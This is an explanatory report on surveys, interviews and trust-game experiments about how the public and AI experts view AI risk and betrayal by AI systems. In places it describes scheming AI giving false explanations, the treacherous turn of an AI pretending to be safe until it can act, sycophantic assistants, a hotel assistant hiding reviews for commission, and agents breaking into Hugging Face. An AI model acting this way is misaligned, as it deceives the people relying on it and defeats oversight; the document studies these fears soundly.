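| "can only do what humans tell them to do" | 41.5% | 25.2% | 33.3% |
| "are designed to operate with the public's best interest" | 28.9% | 29.5% | 41.6% |
| "can make the right decisions without human supervision" | 22.3% | 25.0% | 52.8% |
| "can distinguish what is right and wrong" | 20.2% | 24.1% | 55.6% |
| "should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions" | 65.3% | 23.5% | 11.3% |

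More people agreed than disagreed that these systems only follow orders, though a third disagreed. Before answering, respondents read a description of generative AI that called it "a tool", which may have made them more likely to agree.

The statement about the public's best interest included the word "designed", so respondents who disagreed with it were criticising choices made by the people who build the systems. Eom and colleagues summarise it as whether the systems "can operate in the public's best interest", which makes it sound like a question about a machine's abilities.

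A person can therefore doubt that AI has a will of its own and still fear it because of whoever gives it orders. An AI that always obeys could even leave the traveller worse off. A human travel agent whose manager told him to hide bad reviews might refuse, or quietly warn the traveller, because he knew it was wrong. Most respondents doubted that AI could tell right from wrong, so they could not count on it to refuse.

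The answers about responsibility are harder to interpret. Since 41.5 and 65.3 add up to 106.8, at least 6.8 per cent of respondents must have agreed both that AI only follows orders and that it should answer for its decisions. Ryan would say this makes no sense, because a machine cannot bear responsibility. Some may have meant that the company should answer for the AI's decisions. Others may not have noticed the tension, or may believe that following orders is no excuse.

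### Do people think chatbots have minds?

Psychologists who study this usually separate agency or intelligence, which covers abilities such as planning and deciding, from experience, which covers feelings such as pleasure and resentment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that people can credit a system with the first without the second. Both matter for betrayal. An assistant cannot deceive anyone unless it can plan, and Ryan argues that it cannot betray people partly because it lacks feelings.

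For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults in July and August 2024 to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100. The sample matched the national population by age and sex. Forty-three per cent chose 1, and the other 57 per cent allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious. Their scores work out to an average of about 37.

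In an earlier survey by Colombatto and Fleming, published in 2024, 33 per cent of participants ruled out consciousness in ChatGPT. The ten-point rise suggests that people did not become more inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT in the thirteen months between the surveys, but it can't establish that they became less inclined, because the later participants also did a second task.

Participants also rated 20 more specific capacities, giving an average of 59 to those related to intelligence and 12 to those related to experience. None of the 20 was "wanting" something, which would matter most to someone worried about betrayal, and a rating for "planning" is a poor substitute. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on wording, treats "the model wants" as a separate type of human-like language from "the model thinks" or "the model feels".

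#### More trust or more fear?

The second task tested how readily people followed ChatGPT's advice. Participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier. It was right about 62 per cent of the time, no better than the participants managed alone. When the advice contradicted them, participants changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases.

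People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent were much more likely to take its advice. Consciousness ratings showed no such link, and people who thought it had more feelings were slightly less likely to take its advice. Yet people who rated it as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match).

These results are consistent if the two measures capture different things. People who take advice about populations are relying on the system's knowledge of geography, which having feelings would not improve. People who say they trust the system in general may also be expressing a belief that it means well, which is easier to believe of something with a mind. However, the experiment did not measure fear, and ChatGPT had no obvious reason to mislead anyone in the quiz.

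Research on blame is a little closer to the subject of betrayal, though it concerns harm a robot has already done rather than fear of what it might do. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) cites a study in which people's willingness to blame a harmful robot depended on whether it seemed able to understand what others were thinking.

On the philosophers' account, both good will and betrayal require motives, so someone could consistently both trust and fear a machine more if it had a mind. People who come to see a mind in a chatbot may therefore go from merely relying on it to trusting it, which would leave them open to betrayal. This is a prediction from the theory, and testing it would require following the same people over time.

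Becoming more familiar with AI may not stop people from believing that chatbots have minds. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, people who were more familiar with AI systems attributed more consciousness to them in Colombatto and Fleming's earlier survey. In Annenberg's poll, heavy AI users were the least worried about its effect on the country. If both patterns hold for the same people, seeing a mind in AI is not enough by itself to make someone fear it.

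#### Acting as if it had intentions

Survey answers may also understate how much people treat chatbots as having intentions. *The Embodied Hijack* describes a review of many studies in which users regularly attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledged had none. They did so most consistently when the system used language and responded to what they said.

People also describe things much simpler than chatbots this way. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched an animation of moving triangles and a circle and described a chase, a quarrel and an escape. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because that is the easiest way to predict what it will do. The traveller may find it useful to think that the assistant "wants" her to book, and to check its claims accordingly,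 whatever she believes about its inner life.

Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion, offers an evolutionary explanation for the habit. Mistaking a rustling bush for a predator does little harm, but failing to notice a real predator can be fatal, so natural selection should have favoured people who see intentions too readily. By the same logic, a traveller who wrongly suspects her assistant wastes a few minutes reading reviews, but she could lose much more by wrongly trusting it. However, Barrett was explaining belief in gods and spirits, and the idea remains speculative when applied to AI.

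### How an AI would come to turn on someone

An AI might turn on someone because it wanted to, because its maker designed it to, because a hacker took it over, or because it followed an order too literally. Interviews are a good way to find out which of these causes people have in mind. Few interview studies seem to have asked directly, but two come fairly close.

*Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues, 2021) reports on 25 interviews with Americans, each about two hours long. The FrameWorks Institute, a think tank that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, conducted them over Zoom in October 2020. According to the methods supplement, FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI* (2021), the researchers looked for assumptions that appeared in a large majority of the interviews. Interviews with 25 people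 can reveal common ways of thinking but not how common they are in the country, and only one participant had no education beyond high school. The interviewers also asked about policing, child welfare and health care, where officials and doctors use AI on other people. The interviews took place before anyone relied on AI assistants like those of 2026.

The other study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, is much larger and has different weaknesses. In December 2025, Anthropic invited users of its chatbot Claude to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part in one week. Claude asked what they hoped AI would do for them, and then whether AI could develop in ways contrary to what they valued. Anthropic also used Claude to sort the answers, and one person could raise several concerns. The participants already liked Claude enough to use it, and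 people who suspected it of secretly working against them would probably have declined a long conversation with it.

#### By its own wish

Conklin and colleagues' interviewees had heard of robots "taking over", although fitness trackers and the voice assistant Alexa came to mind more readily. They assumed that AI keeps improving and reasoned that it will therefore eventually surpass people. Many also thought AI incapable of caring about anyone, and one found the idea of robots looking after children or the sick as unrealistic as "a dress made of water". This is another way to fear AI without believing that it has a will or hates people, because the machines would displace humans by being more capable.

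In Anthropic's interviews, 6.7 per cent of people, or about 5,400, raised the danger of AI becoming uncontrollable, misaligned or a threat to human survival. A slightly larger share of American adults, roughly one in ten, wrote about control when Pew asked an open question. An American software engineer told Claude that if someone built superintelligence without solving alignment, "nobody gets to grow up".

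#### By its maker's design

The people interviewed in 2020 mostly trusted technology companies. They thought people who create technology mean well, and that AI would do harm only if a particular designer or user decided to be evil. They rarely raised concerns about a "Big Brother" society, and many welcomed more surveillance as a way to catch criminals and child abusers. The interviewees were more suspicious of social media companies that made money from their data.

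Five years later, Eom and colleagues found that more people disagreed than agreed with the statement about design in the public's interest. Americans may have grown more suspicious of AI companies, as the polls on trust suggest. But people also think more kindly of surveillance when an interview turns to catching child abusers than when they fill in a questionnaire.

In Anthropic's study, 13.1 per cent of people worried about surveillance and privacy, including the exploitation of their data. A Dutch office worker feared AI built for advertising and spying, so that "everything around me becomes smart in a way that slightly works against me". The traveller might describe her fear about the hotel assistant in almost the same way.

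A further 10.8 per cent thought AI was too agreeable, more than the share who mentioned uncontrollable AI. One American said Claude had reinforced her mistaken view of her family's problems and "should have been more critical of me". Lange treats flattery as a conflict of interest when a company profits from keeping people engaged, so complaints like this may be about disloyalty even though the user never mentions the company.

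#### By someone else's hand

The 2020 interviewees found misuse the easiest danger to explain. They saw AI as an objective tool, like a hammer, so they blamed any harm on "bad actors" and wanted the government to watch for them. Participants in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), who described their fears on an interactive platform, also worried that people could badly misuse AI without proper regulation.

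Malicious use came up in 13 per cent of Anthropic's interviews, about twice as often as uncontrollable AI. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about people than about autonomous agents, though by a smaller margin. But Anthropic's category includes scams, weapons and cyberattacks, so the figure doesn't show how many people specifically fear that a hacker will turn their own assistant against them.

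#### By taking orders literally

Alignment researchers often worry that a system will follow its instructions literally rather than as intended. The public seems to mention this much less, and Anthropic's list of concerns has no separate category for it. In 2020, when interviewees saw that AI could cause harm without anyone intending it, they attributed the harm to "glitches and inaccuracies", which they regarded as exceptions in a technology otherwise more accurate than people.

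Unreliability was the most common worry in Anthropic's study, at 26.7 per cent, and most people who raised it had experienced it themselves. Some described it as a character flaw. A Brazilian employee who had to take photographs to convince an AI that it was wrong said that "it felt like talking to a person who wouldn't admit their mistake".

Cheng and colleagues found that people who compared AI to a genie were mostly thinking of the genie's powers, rather than of the way genies in stories often ruin the wisher by granting wishes too literally.

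## Where experts and the public answer the same questions

Alignment researchers often worry about AI systems that follow orders too literally. The public seldom mentions such systems, but the two groups were answering different questions. A few researchers have asked both groups matching questions.

### Pew's paired survey

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It counted people as experts if they lived in the United States, did work or research related to AI, and had written for or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so some of them may never have built an AI system. The researchers weighted the public's answers to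 match the population. They couldn't do this for the experts because nobody has reliable figures on who works in the field, so the expert results represent only those who replied.

| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to harm me than benefit me | 43% | 15% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans in that time | 35% | 20% |
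| I have little or no control over whether AI is used in my life | 59% | 46% |
| I would like more control over how AI is used in my life | 55% | 57% |
| I worry more about too little government regulation than too much | About 60% | 56% |
| I have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Experts expected much less harm than the public did, but they distrusted AI companies almost as much. The question about companies covers carelessness as well as disloyalty, so the answers don't show how many experts would suspect a travel assistant of taking commission. They do suggest that understanding the technology gives people little extra faith in the businesses that sell it.

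Three-quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, but many of them earn their living from it, so their optimism is a poor guide to how a truck driver will fare. Sixty-two per cent of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs, compared with 33 per cent of the public. Theusch's fear for his job puts him closer to the experts than to most other Americans.

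Pew also asked whether people would ever trust AI to make important decisions for them. Sixty-three per cent of the public said this would never happen, while about half of the experts thought it would. If betrayal requires trust, the experts are more likely than the public to expect that people will be exposed to betrayal by AI.

Men were more optimistic than women in both groups, but this doesn't explain the gap between experts and the public. Among experts, 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, well below the 63 per cent of expert men but above the 22 per cent of men in the general public.

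### Machines with feelings

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* that AI researchers, like the public, believe machines will one day have feelings. In May 2024 the team surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They defined subjective experience as perceiving things, and having feelings such as pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view. The table shows each group's median answer, with half of the group below it and half above.

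| Chance that... | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| an AI system had subjective experience in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| one will have it by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| one will have it by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| no AI system ever will | 25% | 10% |

Some respondents instead gave the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50 per cent, and the median was 2050 in both groups. Dreksler and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer and found no significant difference between the groups' forecasts. The public was more sceptical than the experts that it would ever happen.

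The groups differed more about whether subjective experience would make AI systems more dangerous. Among the public, 59 per cent agreed that systems with it would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. Among researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. The argument for expecting AI systems to scheme doesn't depend on their having feelings. Nearly half of these researchers therefore associate greater danger with a trait that the argument doesn't require, although some may have assumed that a system with feelings would also be more capable.

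### Does the public repeat science fiction?

The most detailed comparison is *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them also in Germany. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. Each person rated a random 15 of the statements on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100. On the likelihood scale, −100 means "will not happen" and +100 means "will happen", so the scores are not probabilities.

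| "In 10 years, AI..." | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Personal risk: public | Personal risk: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is misused by criminals" | +68 | +91 | +68 | +78 |
| "supervises our private life" | +56 | +61 | +67 | +65 |
| "is influenced by an elite" | +28 | +52 | +45 | +57 |
| "can no longer be controlled by humans" | +18 | −24 | +57 | +44 |
| "has its own consciousness" | −11 | −52 | +51 | +27 |
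| "considers humans as a threat" | −12 | −47 | +39 | +23 |
| "destroys humanity" | −20 | −76 | +42 | +31 |

Hostile machines like those in *The Terminator* are near the bottom of the German public's list of fears. On average, the public thought AI would probably not come to see humans as a threat and would probably not destroy humanity. Among the 71 statements, both the public and the experts rated misuse by criminals as the greatest risk. The public gave its next-highest risk ratings to surveillance of private life, warfare, and AI that administers justice or makes political decisions. Apart from warfare, these are mostly fears about software used in offices, and none requires a physical robot.

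Some of the evidence does not support the public's view, however. The statements that the public considered much likelier than the experts did include several that resemble film plots: an AI that destroys humanity, has its own consciousness, knows everything or escapes human control. Uncertainty may partly explain this gap. On most subjects, the public's averages were closer to the middle of the scale than the experts', which would be expected if many people were unsure and chose a cautious answer. Such answers could move an average from −76 to −20. Uncertainty is a weaker explanation for the result on human control, where the public's average was on the "will happen" side and the experts' was on the other. Films may have contributed to that difference, but so may news reports or the everyday experience of being unable to reach a person with a complaint.

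The expert figures are also less reliable than they look. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 rated any particular one. The ratings varied so widely that a gap of less than roughly 28 points on a single statement could be due to chance. The gaps on human control (42 points) and the destruction of humanity (56) are large enough to take seriously, but the one on influence by an elite (24) is not. Brauner and colleagues found many of their experts through their own contacts, and 11 of the 119 said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

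The public rated AI watching their private lives as a greater personal risk than AI destroying humanity, even though the destruction of humanity would presumably include them. People were probably allowing for how likely each outcome seemed, although the researchers had asked about likelihood separately.

### Are the experts calm?

Experts look relaxed in the results from Pew and from Germany, but less so when asked for the probability of a disaster. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four surveys of AI researchers by this research group, from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. About half of them estimated the chance of future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent, and the mean was higher,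 at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The median estimate doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only slightly, to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

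These figures have weaknesses. Nine in ten of the people invited didn't answer, and researchers who worry about extinction may have been more or less likely than others to take part. Some respondents may also have taken "disempowerment" to mean something much milder than others did. In the 2023 round, some researchers estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent, twice the median for AI advances in general. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so experts are sensitive to wording too.

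The optimism in Pew's survey is compatible with the estimates in this one. Forty-six per cent of Pew's experts thought AI was unlikely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years. A researcher could agree with them and still see a 10 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment, especially if the estimate has no time limit. Most people would consider a 10 per cent chance unlikely but still too risky when lives are at stake.

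#### It depends on which experts

Surveys disagree partly because they choose different experts. In Pew's survey, 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at companies. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

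Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, recorded video interviews with twelve people who had worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and not all of them were reassuring. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, says that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, a figure he considers absurdly high. Palisade admits that its interviewees are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, and many came from safety teams.

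Alignment researchers tend to be more worried than AI researchers in general. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent a two-question survey to people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by misalignment was 30 per cent. People who fear misalignment are more likely to choose a career preventing it, so the figure partly reflects who enters the field. Alignment researchers have also thought about the problem for longer than most. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

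Experienced forecasters have been much less alarmed than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at about 3 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The median estimate among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events, was 0.38 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged. The superforecasters' skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to a technology with no precedent, but expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting either.

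The institute now also asks the general public about AI. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that the institute asks experts, forecasters and the public for specific predictions and later checks their accuracy. This design has an advantage over most surveys, because people who do well on short-term questions earn some credibility on longer-term ones. In late spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population. The article says AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but calls the odds worrying.

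Members of the public who seek out the subject can give far higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question from the 2023 researcher survey for the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean. It would be wrong to treat this figure as the public's answer, because the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk and the organisers had added a phrase to the question about AI development continuing "unimpeded".

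Experts therefore take the possibility of a catastrophe seriously, and "panic" is a poor description of the public's views. Many Americans tell pollsters that extinction is likely, but very few put AI among their top political issues, and the German public on average expected humanity to survive the next ten years. Experts and the public differ most clearly in how they feel about AI in ordinary life. In Pew's survey, 51 per cent of the public were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with 15 per cent of experts.

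### How close the public's fear comes to misalignment

Members of the public were almost three times as likely as Pew's experts to expect AI to harm them personally. Experts may still agree that other people are at risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts from around the world rated 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025 and judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. They also gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. The threshold for "catastrophic" included financial losses of 100 billion dollars, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The extinction surveys cover only the most extreme of the harms in the theory of misalignment, which range from a bad hotel room for one traveller to harm to all of humanity.

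The German statement that comes closest to describing malice is that AI "considers humans as a threat", and both groups doubted that this would happen. None of the 71 statements describes a misaligned AI that isn't hostile to people. People who expected AI to escape human control may have been imagining such a system, a hostile one, or a society that had handed over too many decisions. The public's fear and misalignment theory both involve a loss of control, but these surveys can't show whether they also agree on its cause.

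**Whether to blame the owner or the system.** Experts and the public both distrust the owners of AI systems. The German experts thought it at least as likely as the public did that AI would come under the influence of an elite, and Pew's experts had little faith in companies. The two groups disagreed about the system itself. The experts leaned towards thinking that AI would act "according to moral concepts" within ten years (+11), while the public leaned firmly the other way (−32). Alignment researchers would probably agree with the public, at least until someone finds a reliable way to give a system the intended goals.

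None of these researchers asked either group whether an AI might hide its intentions. The closest statement in the German study was that AI "explains its decisions", which experts thought likely (+30) and the public rated almost exactly in the middle. An explanation is reassuring only if it is true, and a scheming system would have reason to give a false one. The public's doubt is therefore closer to the theory of scheming AI than the experts' confidence is, though most people were probably thinking of unexplained loan refusals. The respondent who compared AI to a gentle dog that might suddenly bite shared one idea with the theory of the treacherous turn, which is that good behaviour today guarantees nothing. The theory differs in that the AI is only pretending to be safe while it waits for an opportunity.

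**How soon.** AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio reports that researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, and by 2042 in the latest one. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the difference. The German public leaned towards expecting a loss of control within ten years. Theories of misalignment set no date, because the danger depends on what systems can do and what goals they have. Experts who dismiss a disaster in the next ten years may therefore still expect one later.

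Most of the experts and most of the public Pew surveyed feared that government regulation of AI would be too weak. Researchers and the public differed more in Dreksler and colleagues' survey about AI with subjective experience. In that survey, 85 per cent of the public and 68 per cent of researchers wanted developers to introduce safeguards now, while 66 per cent of the public and 41 per cent of researchers wanted governments to regulate immediately. Researchers may have become more willing to accept restrictions since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

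Alignment researchers would also want tests that a scheming system can't recognise as tests, a technical requirement that neither Pew nor Dreksler and colleagues asked about.

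## Games played for money: do people fear betrayal by a machine?

People can tell a pollster that they fear AI without risking any money. Economists instead run games in which players can lose money by trusting the wrong partner, so players who fear betrayal reveal it by refusing bets. These games originally had only human players, but researchers have more recently given some of the roles to machines. Players have often been less wary of the machines than polls would suggest. In the most direct test so far, the risk of betrayal deterred people from relying on a human adviser but not from relying on an algorithm.

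### What betrayal costs

In the binary trust game, a player can either take 10 points, which also gives an anonymous partner 10, or trust the partner to divide a larger sum. An honest partner gives each of them 15 points, while a dishonest one keeps 22 and leaves the player 8.

Suppose she cares only about her average winnings, and the chance of an honest partner is *p*. Trusting is then worth 15*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 + 7*p*, which matches the safe 10 points when *p* is 2/7, about 0.29. Now suppose that being betrayed also hurts as much as losing another *b* points. A betrayal leaves her with the equivalent of 8 − *b*, and she should trust only if *p* is at least

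(2 + *b*) / (7 + *b*)

When *b* is 2, this comes to 4/9, or 0.44. If 40 per cent of partners are honest, she will take the safe 10 points, even though trusting would earn her 10.8 on average.

Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser introduced a way to measure this cost in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004). They asked each player for her minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of an honest partner at which she would trust. The partners committed themselves to an honest or a dishonest split. If the share of partners who chose honestly was at least as high as the player's number, she got the payoff from her own partner's choice. Otherwise she got the safe 10. She had no reason to exaggerate, because her answer couldn't make the partners more honest and too high a number could keep her out of a gamble she wanted.

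A high number might only mean that she dislikes gambling, or dislikes seeing a stranger get 22 points. So other players faced the same payoffs, also with a partner who received money, but a marble drawn from a bowl decided which of the two splits they got. The difference between the groups' average answers measures betrayal aversion, which is being less willing to take a risk when a person's choice, rather than chance, could cause the loss.

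*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) repeated the experiment in five more countries and added the earlier American results, for a total of 833 participants.

| Country | Minimum probability, person decides | Minimum probability, marble decides | Gap | Honest partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 32% |
| United States | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 29% |
| Turkey | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 46% |
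| Switzerland | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 28% |
| China | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 29% |
| Brazil | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 35% |
| All six | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | |

The gaps in China and Brazil could be due to chance. In all six countries, players on average demanded more honesty than their partners offered, so many of them got the safe 10 points.

Even with the marble, players wanted a probability of 0.40, well above the 0.29 that would satisfy someone who cares only about average winnings. Most of that difference is probably due to ordinary dislike of risk. To isolate the effect of betrayal, Bohnet and colleagues set the value of 15 points at 1 and the value of getting 8 points by bad luck at 0. The safe 10 points are then worth 0.40, because players would swap them for the marble gamble at that probability. If being betrayed is worth −*b*, the minimum probability with a human partner is (0.40 + *b*)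 / (1 + *b*). Players wanted 0.55, so *b* is about 0.33. If the average answers can be treated as one player's, being cheated out of 7 points felt about a third worse than losing them to a marble.

Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, had each of 56 students play two versions of the game, one in which a person decided the outcome and one in which chance did. About 45 per cent wanted better odds from a person than from chance, 23 per cent wanted the same odds, and 32 per cent wanted better odds from chance. The average gap was 4 percentage points, compared with 15 in the six-country study. Aimone and colleagues thought the older method had several flaws. For example, players in the two versions might have expected different odds before they answered. In their own experiment, players knew that both sets of odds came from the same group of partners.

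The 32 per cent are hard to explain. They may enjoy finding out that a stranger is honest and be willing to pay a little for it. Or they may have answered the two questions inconsistently, in which case some of the 45 per cent probably did too. Betrayal aversion seems real on average, but weaker and less universal than its name suggests.

### An adviser with something to gain

*Till Tech Do Us Part*, by Kormylo, Adjerid, Ball and Dogan (*Management Science*, 2025), examines whether the same aversion applies to machines. Kormylo's doctoral dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), gives an earlier and longer account of the same research.

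Kormylo expected people to avoid a treacherous algorithm, though less strongly than a treacherous person. One reason was a 2003 study of airbags by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, who asked people to choose between two cars. In a serious crash, the driver of the first car had a 2 per cent chance of dying. The driver of the second had a 1 per cent chance, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the airbag would kill her. The second car was safer, but only about a third of people chose it. Many seemed willing to accept almost twice the risk of death to avoid being killed by a device meant to protect them. However, nobody's life or money was at stake, and people may dislike a deadly airbag without seeing it as a traitor.

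For the main experiment, Kormylo recruited 275 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and met them in groups over video calls. Each participant started with 1,000 points, worth 5 dollars. In each of 40 rounds, participants could choose how much to stake on a single risky asset or leave the choice to an adviser. The market switched unpredictably between good and bad spells.

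Some participants got advice from an algorithm, which they saw only as a graphic. The others got it from Brandon, a business student who joined the video call in professional clothes and whom the experimenter introduced as trained in the task. Brandon only submitted the same algorithm's advice. In a trial with volunteers, following that advice would have earned them 65 per cent more than they earned by themselves.

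After ten rounds, some participants read a warning about either occasional accidental errors or a conflict of interest. In the conflict-of-interest version, the adviser earned money according to how often he invested, and would sometimes "intentionally over-invest" when he wasn't confident in the market. Participants with the algorithm read nearly the same words, including "intentionally", about a program designed to earn revenue this way. A short reminder appeared in every later round. According to Kormylo, neither kind of lapse made the adviser less profitable on average.

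The algorithm with the conflict of interest closely resembles the hotel assistant on commission. Both work well most of the time, earn money for someone when they act, and sometimes act against the person relying on them. The main difference is that participants knew about the algorithm's conflict of interest.

The table shows how often participants used the adviser in the 30 rounds after the warning.

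| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Accidental errors | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Conflict of interest | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The warning about Brandon's conflict of interest cut participants' use of him by 16 percentage points, while the warning about his errors made no difference. Participants learned from both warnings that the adviser had sometimes lost money, so if they had only been worried about their returns, they should have avoided an error-prone Brandon as well. The conflict of interest did not reduce use of the algorithm.

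Participants lost money by avoiding Brandon. Those who had Brandon and no warning earned 10.29 dollars on average, while those whom Kormylo had warned about Brandon's conflict of interest earned 2.15 dollars less, a loss of about a fifth. The evidence for this loss is weaker than the evidence for the change in behaviour, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 per cent of the time. Participants who had the algorithm and read the same warning had no measurable loss.

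#### Would they have felt betrayed?

At the end, participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including one that they would feel betrayed if they took help and lost money. Among those who had Brandon, the average rating for feeling betrayed was 2.7 without a warning about his conflict of interest and 3.6 with one. Worries about being misled and about a violation of trust rose similarly. Among those who had the algorithm, the conflict of interest did not measurably raise any of these ratings.

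People who used the algorithm were less dismissive of betrayal in their answers than in their behaviour. When given no warning, they rated the statement about feeling betrayed 3.1 on average, slightly above the 2.7 for Brandon, though the difference could be due to chance. That average is almost exactly in the middle of the scale, whereas most participants should have disagreed firmly if, as some philosophers hold, machines can disappoint people but not betray them. People may use "betrayed" loosely when they lose money, or may not have ruled out betrayal by an algorithm. Learning that the algorithm had a reason to work against them made no clear difference to their answers.

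#### How far to trust the result

The six groups had between 42 and 51 people each, which is small for such a comparison. The conflict of interest raised use of the algorithm by an estimated 5.5 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so a fall of 8 points, half the size of Brandon's, could still fit the data. The difference between the two advisers was 21.5 points, with a margin of about 19. When Kormylo adjusted for participants' gender, education, investing experience and similar characteristics, this difference shrank to 17.8 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

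The first experiment alone would be suggestive at best, but Kormylo then ran a shorter version with 123 students and a different human adviser. The students came from a laboratory that forbids researchers to deceive participants, so they had good reason to believe the warning. The conflict of interest lowered use of the human adviser by 12 points and raised use of the algorithm by 8. Neither change is conclusive by itself, but the 20-point difference between them is, and it is close to the difference in the first experiment. The students with the human adviser lost 2.13 dollars, also almost the same amount as before. Both experiments were small, but their similar results make the finding a good deal more convincing.

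The experiments still compared a person with an algorithm that had few human features. Brandon, the human adviser, had a name and a face and was on the call. The algorithm was represented by a graphic and, unlike a chatbot of 2026, couldn't explain itself, apologise or ask how a participant felt about the market. So the results may depend more on whether the adviser had a face than on whether it was human. Kormylo similarly suggests that contact with the human adviser may have made people trust him more and therefore fear betrayal more.

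The wording of the warnings may also have mattered. Participants read that Brandon himself earned money by investing, but that investment algorithms "like the one used" were designed to do so. The warning about Brandon sounds more like an accusation than the one about algorithms, which sounds like a fact about the industry.

Participants also risked only a few dollars. Kormylo notes that the airbag study concerned physical safety, and that people might fear betrayal by an algorithm if it controlled an ambulance or a vaccine programme. Participants seemed to react briefly even to the investment algorithm. Its use dropped just after the warning and recovered within about ten rounds, perhaps because people saw that nothing terrible had happened.

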